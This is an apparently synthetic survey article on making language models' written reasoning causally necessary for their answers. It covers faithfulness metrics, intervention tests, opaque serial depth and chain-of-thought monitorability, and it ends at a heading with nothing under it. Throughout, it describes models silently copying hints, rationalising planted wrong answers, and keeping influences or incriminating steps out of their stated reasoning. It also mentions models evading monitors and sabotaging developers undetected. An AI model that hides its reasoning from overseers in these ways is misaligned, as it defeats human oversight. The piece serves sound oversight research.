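# Making a language model's visible reasoning causally necessary for its answers

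## What it means to compute through visible reasoning

Large language models often write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they give an answer. This raises accuracy on hard problems and lets a person or an automated monitor check the text for mistakes or signs of misbehaviour. However, a model can work out its answer directly from the question and write plausible steps that play no part in producing it. A growing number of researchers are trying to make the reasoning causally necessary, so that the model can reach its answer only through the written steps. Their methods include steering the model's internal activations, restricting what the model can read when it answers, and changing how it learns.

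Suppose a model is asked, "What is 47 × 36? A professor guessed 1,702." The correct product is 1,692. The professor's guess is a hint, a cue in the question that suggests an answer, and the model can copy it without multiplying.

### How a transformer writes its reasoning and its answer

A language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or fragment of a word) from the tokens so far. The software picks one, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again. *State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) writes this loop as Sₖ₊₁ = Sₖ ⊕ M(Sₖ), where M is the model, Sₖ is the whole sequence at step k, and ⊕ means appending. The same loop produces both the reasoning and the answer. The paper compares it to solving a problem on a whiteboard when your memory resets every ten seconds. The problem stays on the board, and between resets you can read what is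 there and add one word. After each reset, you start again from whatever the board holds.

Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks built as a stack of layers in which every token position has its own vector. Attention is the only operation that mixes information between positions, according to *KV Cache Compression Through the Lens of Transform Coding* (2026). At each layer, the model computes a query, a key and a value for every position. It compares the current position's query with the keys of all positions so far, converts the matches into weights that sum to one, and uses them to take a weighted sum of the values. *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) gives the result for position t as oₜ = Σⱼ αₜⱼvⱼ, with j running from 1 to t. Position 1 is the start of the question, so the sum always covers the question as well as the reasoning.

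The keys and values of earlier tokens do not change as the text grows, so the software stores them. These cached states can contribute to every later step, according to *Global Importance Estimation for KV Cache Eviction* (2026). The exception is eviction, in which the software saves memory by discarding entries it scores as unimportant. Unless they are evicted, the cached states for "1,702" are as available when the model reaches the first digit of its answer as they were at the start, however long the reasoning is.

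*From Reasoning to Answer* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) measured attention in three distilled versions of DeepSeek R1, smaller models trained on R1's outputs. On mathematics problems, the answer tokens gave substantial attention to the reasoning and relatively little to the question and instructions. The questions were short and far from the answer, which may explain part of the gap. Low average attention to the question also doesn't rule out that the answer draws on it directly, since copying a four-digit number may take very little attention. The paper also found that altering the activations of key reasoning tokens could flip the answer, so the reasoning does carry information to the answer in these models.

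Levy and colleagues stress that the model could recompute everything in the cache from the tokens. This is true given the full sequence, including the question. But the cached states of the reasoning tokens may hold information that the written words do not state, because the model computed those states while attending to the question.

### The mediated path and the direct path

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) uses three variables: the question or prompt P, the reasoning C and the answer A.

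```
P ────► C ────► A
│               ▲
└───────────────┘
```

In the diagram, the mediated path runs P → C → A and the direct path runs P → A. *CASE* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) expresses the same structure in probabilities. An ordinary model generates its reasoning and answer according to p(C|P) · p(A|P,C), where the P in the second factor represents the direct path. If the question influenced the answer only through the reasoning, the second factor would be p(A|C). Wang and colleagues doubt that training can simply impose this form from the start. Training data fix the correct answer, but many reasoning texts would be valid, so a model trained to make its reasoning determine its answer might simply state the answer in its reasoning.

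Three possible responses to the multiplication question show how the paths differ.

| Trace | Reasoning (C) | Answer (A) |
|---|---|---|
| Silent hint-following | "Multiply by the tens, multiply by the units, then add the two results and check the carrying." | 1,702 |
| Open hint-following | "The professor guessed 1,702. That is probably right, so I will go with it." | 1,702 |
| Calculation | "47 × 30 = 1,410 and 47 × 6 = 282. The sum is 1,692." | 1,692 |

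The silent trace would fit almost any multiplication problem, so the model can only have got 1,702 from the question. Ordinary training can encourage answers that don't depend on the visible reasoning. Jia and colleagues trained a small model on arithmetic problems that included the line "A Stanford professor guessed", followed by a number that was right 75% of the time. They rewarded only correct answers, so the model could score about 75% by always copying the guess, without learning any arithmetic. As training went on, it copied wrong guesses more and more often, but its reasoning seldom mentioned them.

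If a model's reasoning doesn't mention a hint, that alone doesn't show whether the hint affected the answer through the mediated path. Suppose the reasoning is "47 × 30 = 1,410 and 47 × 6 = 292, so the sum is 1,702." The hint may have led the model to write 292 instead of 282, after which the answer follows from the written sum. In that case, the hint affected the answer through the written reasoning without being mentioned there. *Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps* describes a similar case, an experiment by the AI developer Anthropic in which a model received a hard problem together with an incorrect expected solution. The model's reasoning rationalised that solution, while a trace of its internal computation showed the model working backwards from the solution.

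Several studies suggest that models often settle on an answer early. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, and concluded that instruction-tuned models often determine their answer before writing any reasoning. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) found that probes at the same early point could predict when a model would go on to rationalise a hinted option. The text that follows could still overturn an early leaning, so this is weaker evidence than it seems that answers do not depend on the reasoning. Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026), in *When Chains of Thought Don’t Matter*, examined that dependence directly. They penalised unfaithful reasoning and found that answers were often still causally independent of the reasoning's content, even when the reasoning was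 long and detailed.

### Sufficiency, completeness and necessity

Jia and colleagues break answering through the reasoning into three properties. They define two of these using entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. If two answers are equally likely given the reasoning, one bit of uncertainty remains. Four equally likely answers leave two bits, and a single certain answer leaves none. H(A|C) is the average uncertainty about the answer A that remains once the reasoning C is known.

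Sufficiency means that H(A|C) is low, so the trace leaves little uncertainty about the answer. The calculation trace is sufficient because anyone who reads it expects 1,692, whereas the silent trace gives only generic advice that fits thousands of products.

Reasoning is complete when I(P;A|C), the mutual information between the question P and the answer A given the reasoning C, is close to zero. This quantity equals H(A|C) − H(A|P,C), which is how much the question reduces uncertainty about the answer for someone who already has the reasoning. Suppose the reasoning leaves 1,692 and 1,702 equally likely, and the professor's guess in the question determines which is the answer. The question then supplies one bit that the reasoning lacked, so the reasoning is incomplete.

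Necessity means that the answer A depends causally on the reasoning C. Transcripts alone cannot establish this, so an experimenter has to change the reasoning, keep the question fixed and see whether the answer changes. If the experimenter edits the calculation trace to read "47 × 6 = 382. The sum is 1,792" and the model answers 1,792, the answer depends on the text. If the model still answers 1,692, it probably worked out the product outside the visible reasoning.

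Each property can hold while the other two fail:

- Sufficiency alone: the reasoning correctly works out 1,692, but the model answers 1,702. An outside reader of the reasoning would be nearly certain of the answer. Yet removing the hint changes the model's answer, and editing the arithmetic does not.
- Completeness alone: the model ignores everything and picks one of four numbers at random. Two bits of uncertainty remain after reading the reasoning, and the question removes none of them. Editing the reasoning has no effect on the odds.
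- Necessity alone: the reasoning says only that the product is "somewhere near 1,700", and the model then accepts the professor's guess because it fits. Changing the estimate to 2,700 would make the model reject the guess, so the reasoning matters. It does not fix the last digits, though, and the question supplies them.

Jia and colleagues call the three properties logically independent, but if I(P;A|C) and H(A|C) both describe the model's own answers, perfectly sufficient reasoning is automatically complete. This is because entropy cannot be negative, so I(P;A|C) can never exceed H(A|C). Reasoning can be sufficient without being complete in their framework because they measure sufficiency with a separate reader model, which can be confident about an answer the first model did not give.

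Perhaps the most awkward case in practice is reasoning that is sufficient and complete but unnecessary. A model that can multiply 47 by 36 internally may write out a correct calculation without using it to produce the answer. Only an intervention would expose the problem, because the transcript looks ideal.

### Dependence, disclosure and detection

People who want trustworthy reasoning may want the answer to depend on the reasoning, the reasoning to disclose what influenced the answer, or a monitor to be able to detect a particular behaviour by reading the reasoning. The word "faithfulness" often covers both dependence and disclosure, since it refers to a match between the reasoning and the computation behind the answer. "Monitorability" refers to detection. Guan and colleagues define it as "a monitor's ability to accurately predict a specified property of an agent's actions", a definition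 that later work has adopted. Monitorability therefore depends on the monitor and the property as well as on the reasoning.

The open trace discloses the hint, but the answer might still not depend on the reasoning. The model could write about the professor and then copy 1,702 directly from the question. Changing the number in the reasoning to 1,802 would show whether the model had done this. Disclosure tests usually check whether the reasoning mentions the hint. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that such tests overstate how unfaithful reasoning is.

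A model may need its visible reasoning to reach an answer, yet leave out of that reasoning factors that influenced the answer. This is the more worrying case for anyone who hopes that making the reasoning necessary will also make it disclose those factors. In *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) gave the eight-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B thyroid cases to sort into ten diagnoses. They counted the reasoning as necessary only where the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the correct diagnosis without it. They then removed one patient attribute at a time and compared how often the model reached the correct diagnosis. The patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct responses, and an entry called "query on thyroxine" influenced at least 24%. The reasoning almost never described either as a factor.

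Bürger and colleagues also tested whether the attribute influenced the answer directly or through the reasoning. They held fixed the internal state of reasoning that the model had written without the attribute, then inserted the attribute only for the answer. The effect shrank to about 7% of its full size for sex and 14% for the thyroxine entry. Most of the influence had therefore gone through the reasoning without being stated there, much as the hint does in the trace with the wrong partial product. Closing the direct path from the attribute to the answer would do little to prevent this. Bürger and colleagues suspect that an influence will show up in the text once a model needs to devote many consecutive steps to it, but they have not tested that.

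Detection can succeed or fail independently of the other two aims. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) had a model analyse code for security flaws. Suppressing one direction in its activations, linked to a step in its stated reasoning, changed 15 of 59 verdicts, compared with 5 to 11 for random directions, which is modest evidence that the step mattered. A jury of three language models then graded the analyses, given the code, the reasoning and the reference answer. Its grades matched the human grades 42% of the time, whereas always choosing the most common grade would have matched 53% of the time. In a second study, a monitor correctly identified whether an expert's supposed endorsement had changed the answer in all 22 cases. A rule based only on the final answer did equally well, so the monitor's success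 is not evidence about the reasoning.

### Why overseers want dependence

Dependence guarantees neither disclosure nor detection, but *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) gives the main argument for pursuing it. The paper distinguishes two reasons why a model's reasoning might be informative. A model may have a propensity to think out loud, which is useful but could disappear if training changes or the model learns that someone is watching. Or it may need to think out loud to do the task. A monitor that relies on this need is harder to evade, because a model that left out the reasoning could no longer do the task.

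During a single pass, information moves up through a fixed number of layers. A result that forms near the top can return to the bottom only as a token the model has written. This architecture therefore forces any sufficiently long chain of dependent steps to pass through the text, which acts as working memory. Korbak and colleagues expect many of the most severe risks, such as a model sabotaging its developer's work while avoiding detection, to require planning long enough to depend on this memory. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2026) recommends that developers, all else equal, prefer architectures that need written reasoning for long serial computation.

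Korbak and colleagues acknowledge limits to this argument. A model might use words in ways that people cannot decode, or write benign steps while keeping the incriminating ones in its activations. Some harmful actions may need little reasoning. The argument also applies only to tasks that are too long for a single pass, and 47 × 36 may well not be one of them. On shorter tasks, a model can reach the answer without relying on its visible reasoning, and whether a given model does so has to be tested.

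## Testing whether the model needs and uses its visible reasoning

### Accuracy with and without reasoning

The simplest way to test whether a model needs its visible reasoning is to ask it the same questions with and without written reasoning and compare the scores. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) did this with a 175-billion-parameter assistant model in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. Reasoning raised the model's accuracy from 28% to 43% on AQuA, a set of algebra word problems. On ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, the model scored 96% either way, so it didn't need written reasoning there.

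Newer models can do far more without writing out their reasoning. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* covers 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026), on 43 benchmarks, using prompts and restrictions on the output format to stop each model from reasoning before it answered. It reports the results as a time horizon, which is how long a person typically takes to do tasks that the model gets right half the time. GPT-5.5's horizon was about three minutes, and the horizon has doubled roughly every year since 2019. Most people can multiply 47 by 36 on paper in less than three minutes, so a recent model may well not need to write out the steps.

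The gap in accuracy between answers with and without reasoning can mislead in two ways. The score without reasoning may be low only because the model did not follow the instruction to answer at once, or because the software could not find the answer in its output. The average also hides differences between questions. Bürger and colleagues avoided the second problem in their thyroid experiment by judging separately for each case whether the model needed its reasoning.

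### Opaque serial depth

Accuracy tests cover only the tasks someone has thought to try. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) instead derives a limit from the network's design. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest computation a network can do without producing an interpretable intermediate step.

To measure length, they treat the network as a circuit of simple gates. Each gate either combines two numbers, such as by adding or multiplying them, or applies a function to one number. Gates that do not depend on each other can work at the same time, so the measure is depth, the number of gates in the longest chain from input to output. Adding eight numbers has a depth of three, because the circuit can add four pairs at once, then two pairs of results, then the last pair. In general, adding n numbers has a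 depth of log₂ n, rounded up.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate the depth of a small network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. The first layer multiplies and then applies a function, for a depth of 2. The second multiplies, adds four products and applies a function, for a depth of 4. The output unit multiplies and adds, for a depth of 3, which brings the total to 9.

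The same function can have many circuits, so the definition takes the shallowest:

```
Depth(f) = min over circuits C that compute f of
           ( max over paths in C of path length )
```

The size of C may grow only polynomially with the number of parameters. Otherwise, a huge lookup table would count as a shallow circuit for almost any function. For a language model, the user marks some points, normally the tokens, as interpretable and takes the greatest depth between consecutive marked points. In a transformer that writes readable reasoning, this is the depth of a single forward pass.

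Any circuit that computes a network's function gives an upper bound on the depth of the shallowest one, which nobody knows how to find for a real network. For Google's Gemma 3 models at their maximum text length, Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated bounds of 4,490 for the 1-billion-parameter version, 6,206 for 4 billion, 8,754 for 12 billion and 11,662 for 27 billion. The bound for the largest is 11,322 + 20 log₂ T, where T is the number of tokens, so doubling the length of the text adds only 20 steps. Writing out reasoning raises the limit on serial computation far more, by about a thousandfold for 1,000 tokens, because each new token allows another full pass that builds on the last. However, the bounds count elementary arithmetic operations, and a model may need hundreds of these for what a person would call one step of reasoning.

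The paper also includes software that calculates bounds on opaque depth automatically, though these are about 28% higher than the bounds calculated by hand. Brown-Cohen and colleagues applied the software to a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only a few of the many small subnetworks in a layer. The model had 91 billion parameters, about 11 billion of them active for any one token. Its bound was 4,096, compared with 11,268 for the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 by the same method. The researchers conclude that mixture-of-experts models probably have lower opaque depth than dense ones.

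That comparison is suggestive at best. The mixture-of-experts figure is for 28 layers and 512 tokens, whereas the Gemma figure is for the maximum length. Length explains little of the gap, since by the hand-derived formula, cutting the length to 512 tokens would lower Gemma's bound by only 128. The number of layers matters much more, so a dense model with 28 layers would have been a better comparison.

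Other architectural changes have larger effects. In the table, L is the number of layers, D is the length of the activation vectors, T is the number of tokens and R is the number of reasoning steps.

| Architecture | How opaque serial depth grows |
|---|---|
| Transformer with readable reasoning | L(log T + log D) |
| Recurrent network, which passes a hidden state from token to token | (L + T) log D |
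| Transformer that reasons in unreadable vectors instead of words | R · L(log T + log D) |
| Model with an unreadable memory that persists between queries | No bound in terms of L, T and D |

A model that reasons in vectors can therefore do long computations internally, whereas an ordinary transformer has to write them down. This analysis depends on whether the written tokens are interpretable, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave partly to judgement. They suggest checking whether a reader can answer questions about the computation from the text, and cite *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025), by Emmons and colleagues, as a demanding version of this check. Emmons and colleagues chose tasks that models could do well only with written reasoning, then tried to get the models to complete them without alerting a monitor. The models struggled,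 but Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect that enough fine-tuning aimed at evasion would eventually succeed.

### Changing the reasoning

A model that needs its reasoning on hard problems may not use it on easier ones. To test for this, Lanham and colleagues introduced four ways of altering the reasoning, which later studies also use. They collected 100 samples of reasoning for each question in eight multiple-choice sets, and the samples averaged four sentences.

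In a truncation test, the experimenter cuts the reasoning short and asks the model for its answer immediately. In the multiplication example, the cut might come after "47 × 30 = 1,410". If the model already answers 1,692, it did not need to write the remaining steps. Lanham and colleagues cut each trace after every sentence and plotted how often the answer matched the one given after the full trace. They summarised the plot by the area over the curve, which is zero if the answer never changes and larger if the model reaches its final answer late.

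For the second test, another model rewrote one sentence of the reasoning to contain an error, and the original model continued from there. In one problem, 30% of a population owned a television and 24% of those owners had at least four. When the error changed 24% to 20%, the model calculated 6% and chose 4.67% from the options instead of the correct 7.2%.

| Question set | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Area over curve, truncation | Area over curve, mistakes |
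|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 28% | 43% | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 42% | 43% | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 68% | 71% | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 71% | 66% | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 59% | 63% | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| OpenBookQA (science) | 82% | 84% | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| ARC Challenge (science) | 88% | 90% | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| ARC Easy (science) | 96% | 96% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

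On AQuA, the reasoning changed the answer more than 60% of the time, compared with less than 10% on the three science sets. Comparing accuracy alone would have missed how much the answers depended on the reasoning on LogiQA, where accuracy rose by only one point but dependence was the second highest of the eight sets. The reasoning there must have corrected only slightly more answers than it made wrong.

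Both tests can underestimate how much a model uses its visible reasoning. A model that attends closely to its reasoning may detect the planted mistake, correct it and return to its original answer. If the reasoning is cut off one step early, the model may do the last step internally and give the same answer, even though it relied on all the earlier steps.

Lanham and colleagues used their other two tests to rule out other reasons why writing out reasoning might help. In one, a model that could not see the question paraphrased the start of the reasoning, and the original model continued from the new wording. Accuracy barely changed, so the benefit probably did not come from information encoded in particular phrases. In the other, they replaced the whole trace with an equally long string of dots as filler tokens. This gave the model more positions at which to compute but no reasoning to read,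 and accuracy did not rise on any task.

The earlier finding that filler tokens don't help no longer holds for many recent models. These models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, do better on mathematics problems when filler tokens separate the question from the answer. So if a current model benefits from reasoning, experimenters can no longer assume that the content of the text is responsible.

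Model size also affected the results. On seven of the eight sets, reasoning changed the answers of a 13-billion-parameter model more often than those of the 175-billion-parameter model. On addition problems, models depended less on reasoning as they got larger and as the sums got easier. A test result therefore applies to one model on one kind of task, and a more capable successor may not rely on reasoning where the older model did.

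### Direct and indirect effects

Lanham and colleagues' interventions leave the question alone, so they say little about the direct path. Wang and colleagues add a test in which the question changes and the reasoning stays fixed. Let A(P, C) be the answer the model gives when it sees question P and reasoning C, and let P′ and C′ be altered versions. The two measures, which Paul and colleagues had used in 2024, are:

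```
Controlled indirect effect:  how often A(P, C′) differs from A(P, C)
Controlled direct effect:    how often A(P′, C) differs from A(P, C)
```

In the multiplication example, editing the reasoning so that it arrives at 1,792 tests the indirect effect. Changing the question to 47 × 37 while leaving the reasoning for 47 × 36 in place tests the direct effect. A model that relies on its reasoning would still answer 1,692, while a model that answers 1,739 must have taken the new number from the question. Ideally, the indirect effect is high and the direct effect is low.

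These tests present the model with a question and reasoning that do not belong together. A careful model might notice the mismatch and redo the sum, which would look like a shortcut. Natural effects reduce this problem by using only reasoning that the model itself writes. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* applies them to hints. Suppose P is the plain question, P′ is the question with the professor's guess, and C(P) and C(P′) are the reasoning the model writes for each. If Y is the probability of the answer 1,702, then:

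```
Natural direct effect   = Y(P′, C(P)) − Y(P, C(P))
Natural indirect effect = Y(P, C(P′)) − Y(P, C(P))
```

Suppose the model has a 2% chance of answering 1,702 to the plain question. Adding the professor's guess while keeping the original reasoning raises this to 10%, a direct effect of 8 percentage points. Keeping the plain question but swapping in the reasoning that contains "47 × 6 = 292" raises it to 70%, an indirect effect of 68 points. Most of the guess's effect therefore comes through the reasoning, even though the reasoning never mentions the professor. The two effects need not add up to the total effect, since a hint may influence the answer more when the reasoning leaves it open.

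For their main results, Wang and colleagues rely on the truncation and filler-token tests, which Zaman and Srivastava (2025) had found to be among the most reliable. Wang and colleagues' filler test checks whether the answer changes when dots replace the reasoning, while the original checked whether dots improve accuracy.

### Comparing whole answer distributions

Counting changed answers misses smaller shifts. A model's confidence can drop from 90% to 55% while its answer stays the same. Jia and colleagues therefore compare the probabilities of all possible answers. They use an attention mask to stop the answer tokens from attending to either the question or the reasoning, and leave the text itself unedited.

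They measure the change with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, D(p‖q) = Σ p(a) ln[p(a)/q(a)], summed over the possible answers a. It is zero when the two distributions are the same and grows as q gives less probability to answers that p favours. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The two metrics are:

```
KL-DE  = D( p(A|P,C) ‖ p(A|C) )    masks the question
KL-Nec = D( p(A|P,C) ‖ p(A|P) )    masks the reasoning
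```

A high KL-DE indicates a strong direct effect of the question, and a high KL-Nec is meant to indicate that the reasoning is necessary.

Suppose there are two possible answers and the model normally gives them probabilities of (0.90, 0.10). Masking the question changes these to (0.60, 0.40), and masking the reasoning changes them to (0.85, 0.15). Then:

```
KL-DE  = 0.90 ln(0.90/0.60) + 0.10 ln(0.10/0.40) = 0.226 nats
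KL-Nec = 0.90 ln(0.90/0.85) + 0.10 ln(0.10/0.15) = 0.011 nats
```

Losing the question matters about 20 times as much as losing the reasoning, so the answer depends mainly on the question. This does not prove that the model normally ignores its reasoning, because it may fall back on the question when it can't read anything else. Masking the question also removes less information than deleting it would, because the cached states of the reasoning can still hold information from the question.

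Jia and colleagues also measure how sensitive the answer is to tiny changes in each token. Let e_t be the vector that represents token t at the model's input and L_A the loss on the answer, which is low when the model gives the answer high probability. The size of the gradient, g_t = ‖∂L_A/∂e_t‖₂, indicates how much a small change to that vector would alter the loss. They then calculate the shares that belong to the question and to the reasoning:

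```
Grad-DE  = (sum of g_t over the question)  / (sum of g_t over all tokens)
Grad-Nec = (sum of g_t over the reasoning) / (sum of g_t over all tokens)
```

If the gradients sum to 2 over the question, 6 over the reasoning and 2 over the answer, Grad-DE is 0.2 and Grad-Nec is 0.6. Unlike masking, measuring gradients leaves the model's computation intact, but it captures only the effect of very small changes and doesn't show what would happen if a sentence were missing. The shares use sums instead of averages, so longer reasoning gets a larger share even if each token matters no more than before.

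### Checking the metrics against acknowledged hints

To test their metrics, Jia and colleagues compared two models on questions with hints from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. They kept only the cases where the hint changed the answer and had four language models judge whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint's influence. The judges found that it did in 89.4% of these cases for Qwen3-8B and 54.3% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B. A good metric should therefore rate Qwen's reasoning as more faithful.

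The gradient shares put the two models in the right order, as did the entropy of the answer for a separate model that read only the reasoning. KL-Nec put them in the wrong order, and the difference was statistically significant. Masking the reasoning had less effect on Qwen, the model that acknowledged hints more often. This may be because a model that can't see its reasoning can still copy the hint from the question, so its answer barely changes even if it normally reaches that answer through its reasoning.

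This validation is weak because, with only two models to rank, a worthless metric has an even chance of getting the order right. The standard is also acknowledgement, which differs from dependence, as the partial product of 292 illustrates. Measurements of acknowledgement are also unreliable. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, found acknowledgement rates from 39.7% to 89.9% across 12 open-weight reasoning models, and reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 points apart. Jia and colleagues' two models are 35 points apart, so their order is probably right, but a smaller gap would be hard to judge.

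KL metrics can also mislead when the model is almost certain of its answer, as it often is after training. Suppose masking the question makes a model switch from one confident answer to another. A switch from (0.99, 0.01) to (0.01, 0.99) gives a divergence of 4.5 nats, while a switch from (0.9999, 0.0001) to (0.0001, 0.9999) gives 9.2 nats. The model behaves almost identically in the two cases, but the measured effect doubles because the logarithm magnifies differences between tiny probabilities. The question and the reasoning may also each be enough to make the model nearly certain of the same answer. Masking either one then gives a divergence close to zero, so the metric can't show which one the model used.

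Jia and colleagues saw this instability in a model they had trained to repair code. As the uncertainty of the answer varied, the model's KL-DE changed irregularly, while its Grad-DE changed smoothly. The division in the gradient metrics may help because it cancels any overall shrinking of the gradients as the model grows more certain. Jia and colleagues then used gradient shares as their main measure when they [trained models to favour the path through the reasoning](#training-updates-that-favour-the-path-through-the-reasoning).

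The KL metrics are still useful when a model's weights are unavailable, because researchers can compute them by running a second, open model on the same question and reasoning. However, if the second model can solve the problem without the reasoning, its KL-Nec will be low even if the first model needed every step.

### Genuine, scaffolding and decorative reasoning

In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) test both whether models need their visible reasoning and whether they use it. They gave 16 models up to six tasks, including classifying film reviews as positive or negative and solving school mathematics problems. They measured how much reasoning improved accuracy, then deleted one sentence of the reasoning at a time and recorded how often the answer changed, which they call step necessity. They sorted every combination of model and task using a threshold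 of 20 on each measure.

| Category | Accuracy gain from reasoning | Step necessity | Combinations | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine | Over 20 points | Over 20% | 7 | Nemotron-Ultra on mathematics: 43 points, 89% |
| Scaffolding | Over 20 points | 20% or less | 6 | Kimi-K2.5 on mathematics: 94 points, 1% |
| Decorative | 20 points or less | 20% or less | 9 | DeepSeek-V3.2 on reviews: −1 point, 11% |

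No combination had both high step necessity and a small gain in accuracy. Basu and Chakraborty take this as support for their scheme, arguing that reasoning must help if its steps matter. The LogiQA result contradicts this argument, since the reasoning text there often changed the answer but hardly improved accuracy.

GPT-5.4's answers about reviews changed after only 0.1% of deletions, while the answers of OpenAI's o4-mini changed after 74% to 88% of deletions on five of the six tasks. On mathematics, two distilled DeepSeek-R1 models changed their answers after 91% and 93% of deletions. When Basu and Chakraborty told DeepSeek-V3.2 to explain why each step was necessary, step necessity rose only from 14.1% to 15.4%.

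Several of the figures suggest faults in the measurement. Without reasoning, Kimi-K2.5 classified only 3% of reviews correctly. Basu and Chakraborty tried three more answer formats, got 0% each time, and concluded that the model could not do the task without reasoning. But guessing would be right about half the time, so scores near zero point to missing or unreadable answers.

The o4-mini result has the same problem. Given a review and one sentence of its reasoning, o4-mini repeated its original verdict only 1.6% of the time, again on a choice between two options. Its step necessity would also be inflated if the software failed to read most of its replies and counted them as changed answers. Such errors can be large. After Basu and Chakraborty corrected the program that extracted answers on a news classification task, Claude Opus's measured accuracy rose from 27% to 86% and its step necessity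 fell from 73% to 3.5%.

Basu and Chakraborty attribute genuine reasoning to reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, which rewards a model for reaching correct answers. Their evidence is weak. Grok-4's developer has not disclosed how it trained the model's reasoning mode, so they infer from the mode's behavior that it lacked such training. They also place GPT-OSS-120B among the general-purpose models with decorative reasoning, but Young lists it as a reasoning model trained with reinforcement learning.

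Low step necessity is easier to believe, but it does not show that a model ignored its reasoning as a whole. The model could still see the question, and other sentences may have repeated the deleted one. Basu and Chakraborty reply that a model with k independent routes to its answer should have a step necessity of up to 1/k, so GPT-5.4 would need an implausible 1,000 routes. This argument fails because step necessity can be zero with only two routes, if each can produce the answer when a step is deleted from the other.

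Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, give direct evidence of redundancy. They replaced a step with an alternative, had a model rewrite everything after it, and repeated this k times. For reasoning that originally reached the correct answer, they scored the step as

```
PNS ≈ 1 − (1/k) · (sum of the validation scores of the k rewritten traces)
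```

where PNS stands for the probability that the step is necessary and sufficient. A step scores low if the model can easily reach a valid solution without it. Removing low-scoring steps cut the average solution to a set of school mathematics problems from 8.1 steps to 2.0, while accuracy went from 90% to 97%. The procedure uses the known answers to choose which traces to prune, so the gain in accuracy may partly reflect selection. The shortening alone shows how much of a trace can be dispensable when the rest still does its job.

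Another of Basu and Chakraborty's experiments fits this explanation. They wrote reviews with either one clear cue or several conflicting ones, such as terrible acting and a beautiful story. For three models whose reasoning had looked decorative, step necessity was 3% to 18% with a single cue and 28% to 35% with conflicting cues, where deleting one observation can change the verdict.

### Whether the reasoning is in the text at all

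All these tests involve changing the text, or the model's access to it, and observing the effect. In *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, Wenshuo Wang (2026) argues that researchers should look for reasoning in the model's hidden states by default. Wang treats the written text as a partial report that sometimes influences those states, and contrasts this view with two others, that the text itself carries the reasoning and that writing helps mainly by giving the model more computation.

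Wang cites three kinds of evidence. First, visible reasoning is often incomplete or unfaithful, which counts against the view that it is the model's actual reasoning. Second, probes can predict whether an intermediate or final answer will be correct before the model has written the relevant steps. Third, researchers have improved reasoning by altering a small number of internal features, without asking the model to write out any steps. Extra computation alone does not explain why those particular features matter.

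The probe evidence is the weakest of the three. A hidden state may contain information that the model never uses, and early signs of an answer don't show that the model has already worked out the solution. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that hidden states generally contain only limited information about later reasoning, and that this information drops off quickly for steps further ahead. The limit on what a model can compute in one pass also makes a complete early solution less likely.

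Most existing experiments cannot settle the dispute, since asking for written reasoning changes the text, the hidden states and the amount of computation together. Wang proposes six conditions to separate them. For a model that must otherwise answer 47 × 36 immediately, they might look like this:

| Condition | What the experimenter does |
|---|---|
| Baseline | Asks for the answer at once |
| Text | Inserts "47 × 30 = 1,410 and 47 × 6 = 282" |
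| Text control | Inserts correct sums of the same length that have nothing to do with the problem |
| Hidden states | Copies in activations from a run in which the model had worked out 282 |
| Hidden-state control | Copies in activations from an unrelated run |
| Added compute | Gives the model extra computation, such as filler tokens, with no useful content |

If the relevant sums help and the irrelevant ones do not, the content of the text matters. The two hidden-state conditions can be compared in the same way. If added compute alone produces most of the improvement, neither the text nor any particular hidden state contributes much. Wang also recommends recording when the answer becomes fixed in the hidden states, because accuracy alone may not show whether the text or an earlier internal decision produced the answer.

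Wang then compared families of methods that work through text, hidden states or added compute, using three models and an equal total budget. On GSM8K-Platinum, a corrected set of school mathematics problems, methods that altered hidden states did best, by 1.9 percentage points. Preserving the relevant hidden states while corrupting the text gave accuracy 4.9 points higher than preserving the text while removing those states. On harder mathematics problems, where searching through many attempts helps, added compute did best, by 3.4 points. These results give little evidence that ordinary written reasoning controls the answer.

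The outcome was different on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several documents. Wang made success depend on an explicit written plan for retrieving those facts. Text-based methods scored 2.3 points higher, and corrupting the text now hurt performance by 1.9 points more than removing the hidden states did. These margins are small, but they suggest that how much a model depends on its text is partly determined by the task setup, which a designer can change.

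## Steering the model while it reasons and answers

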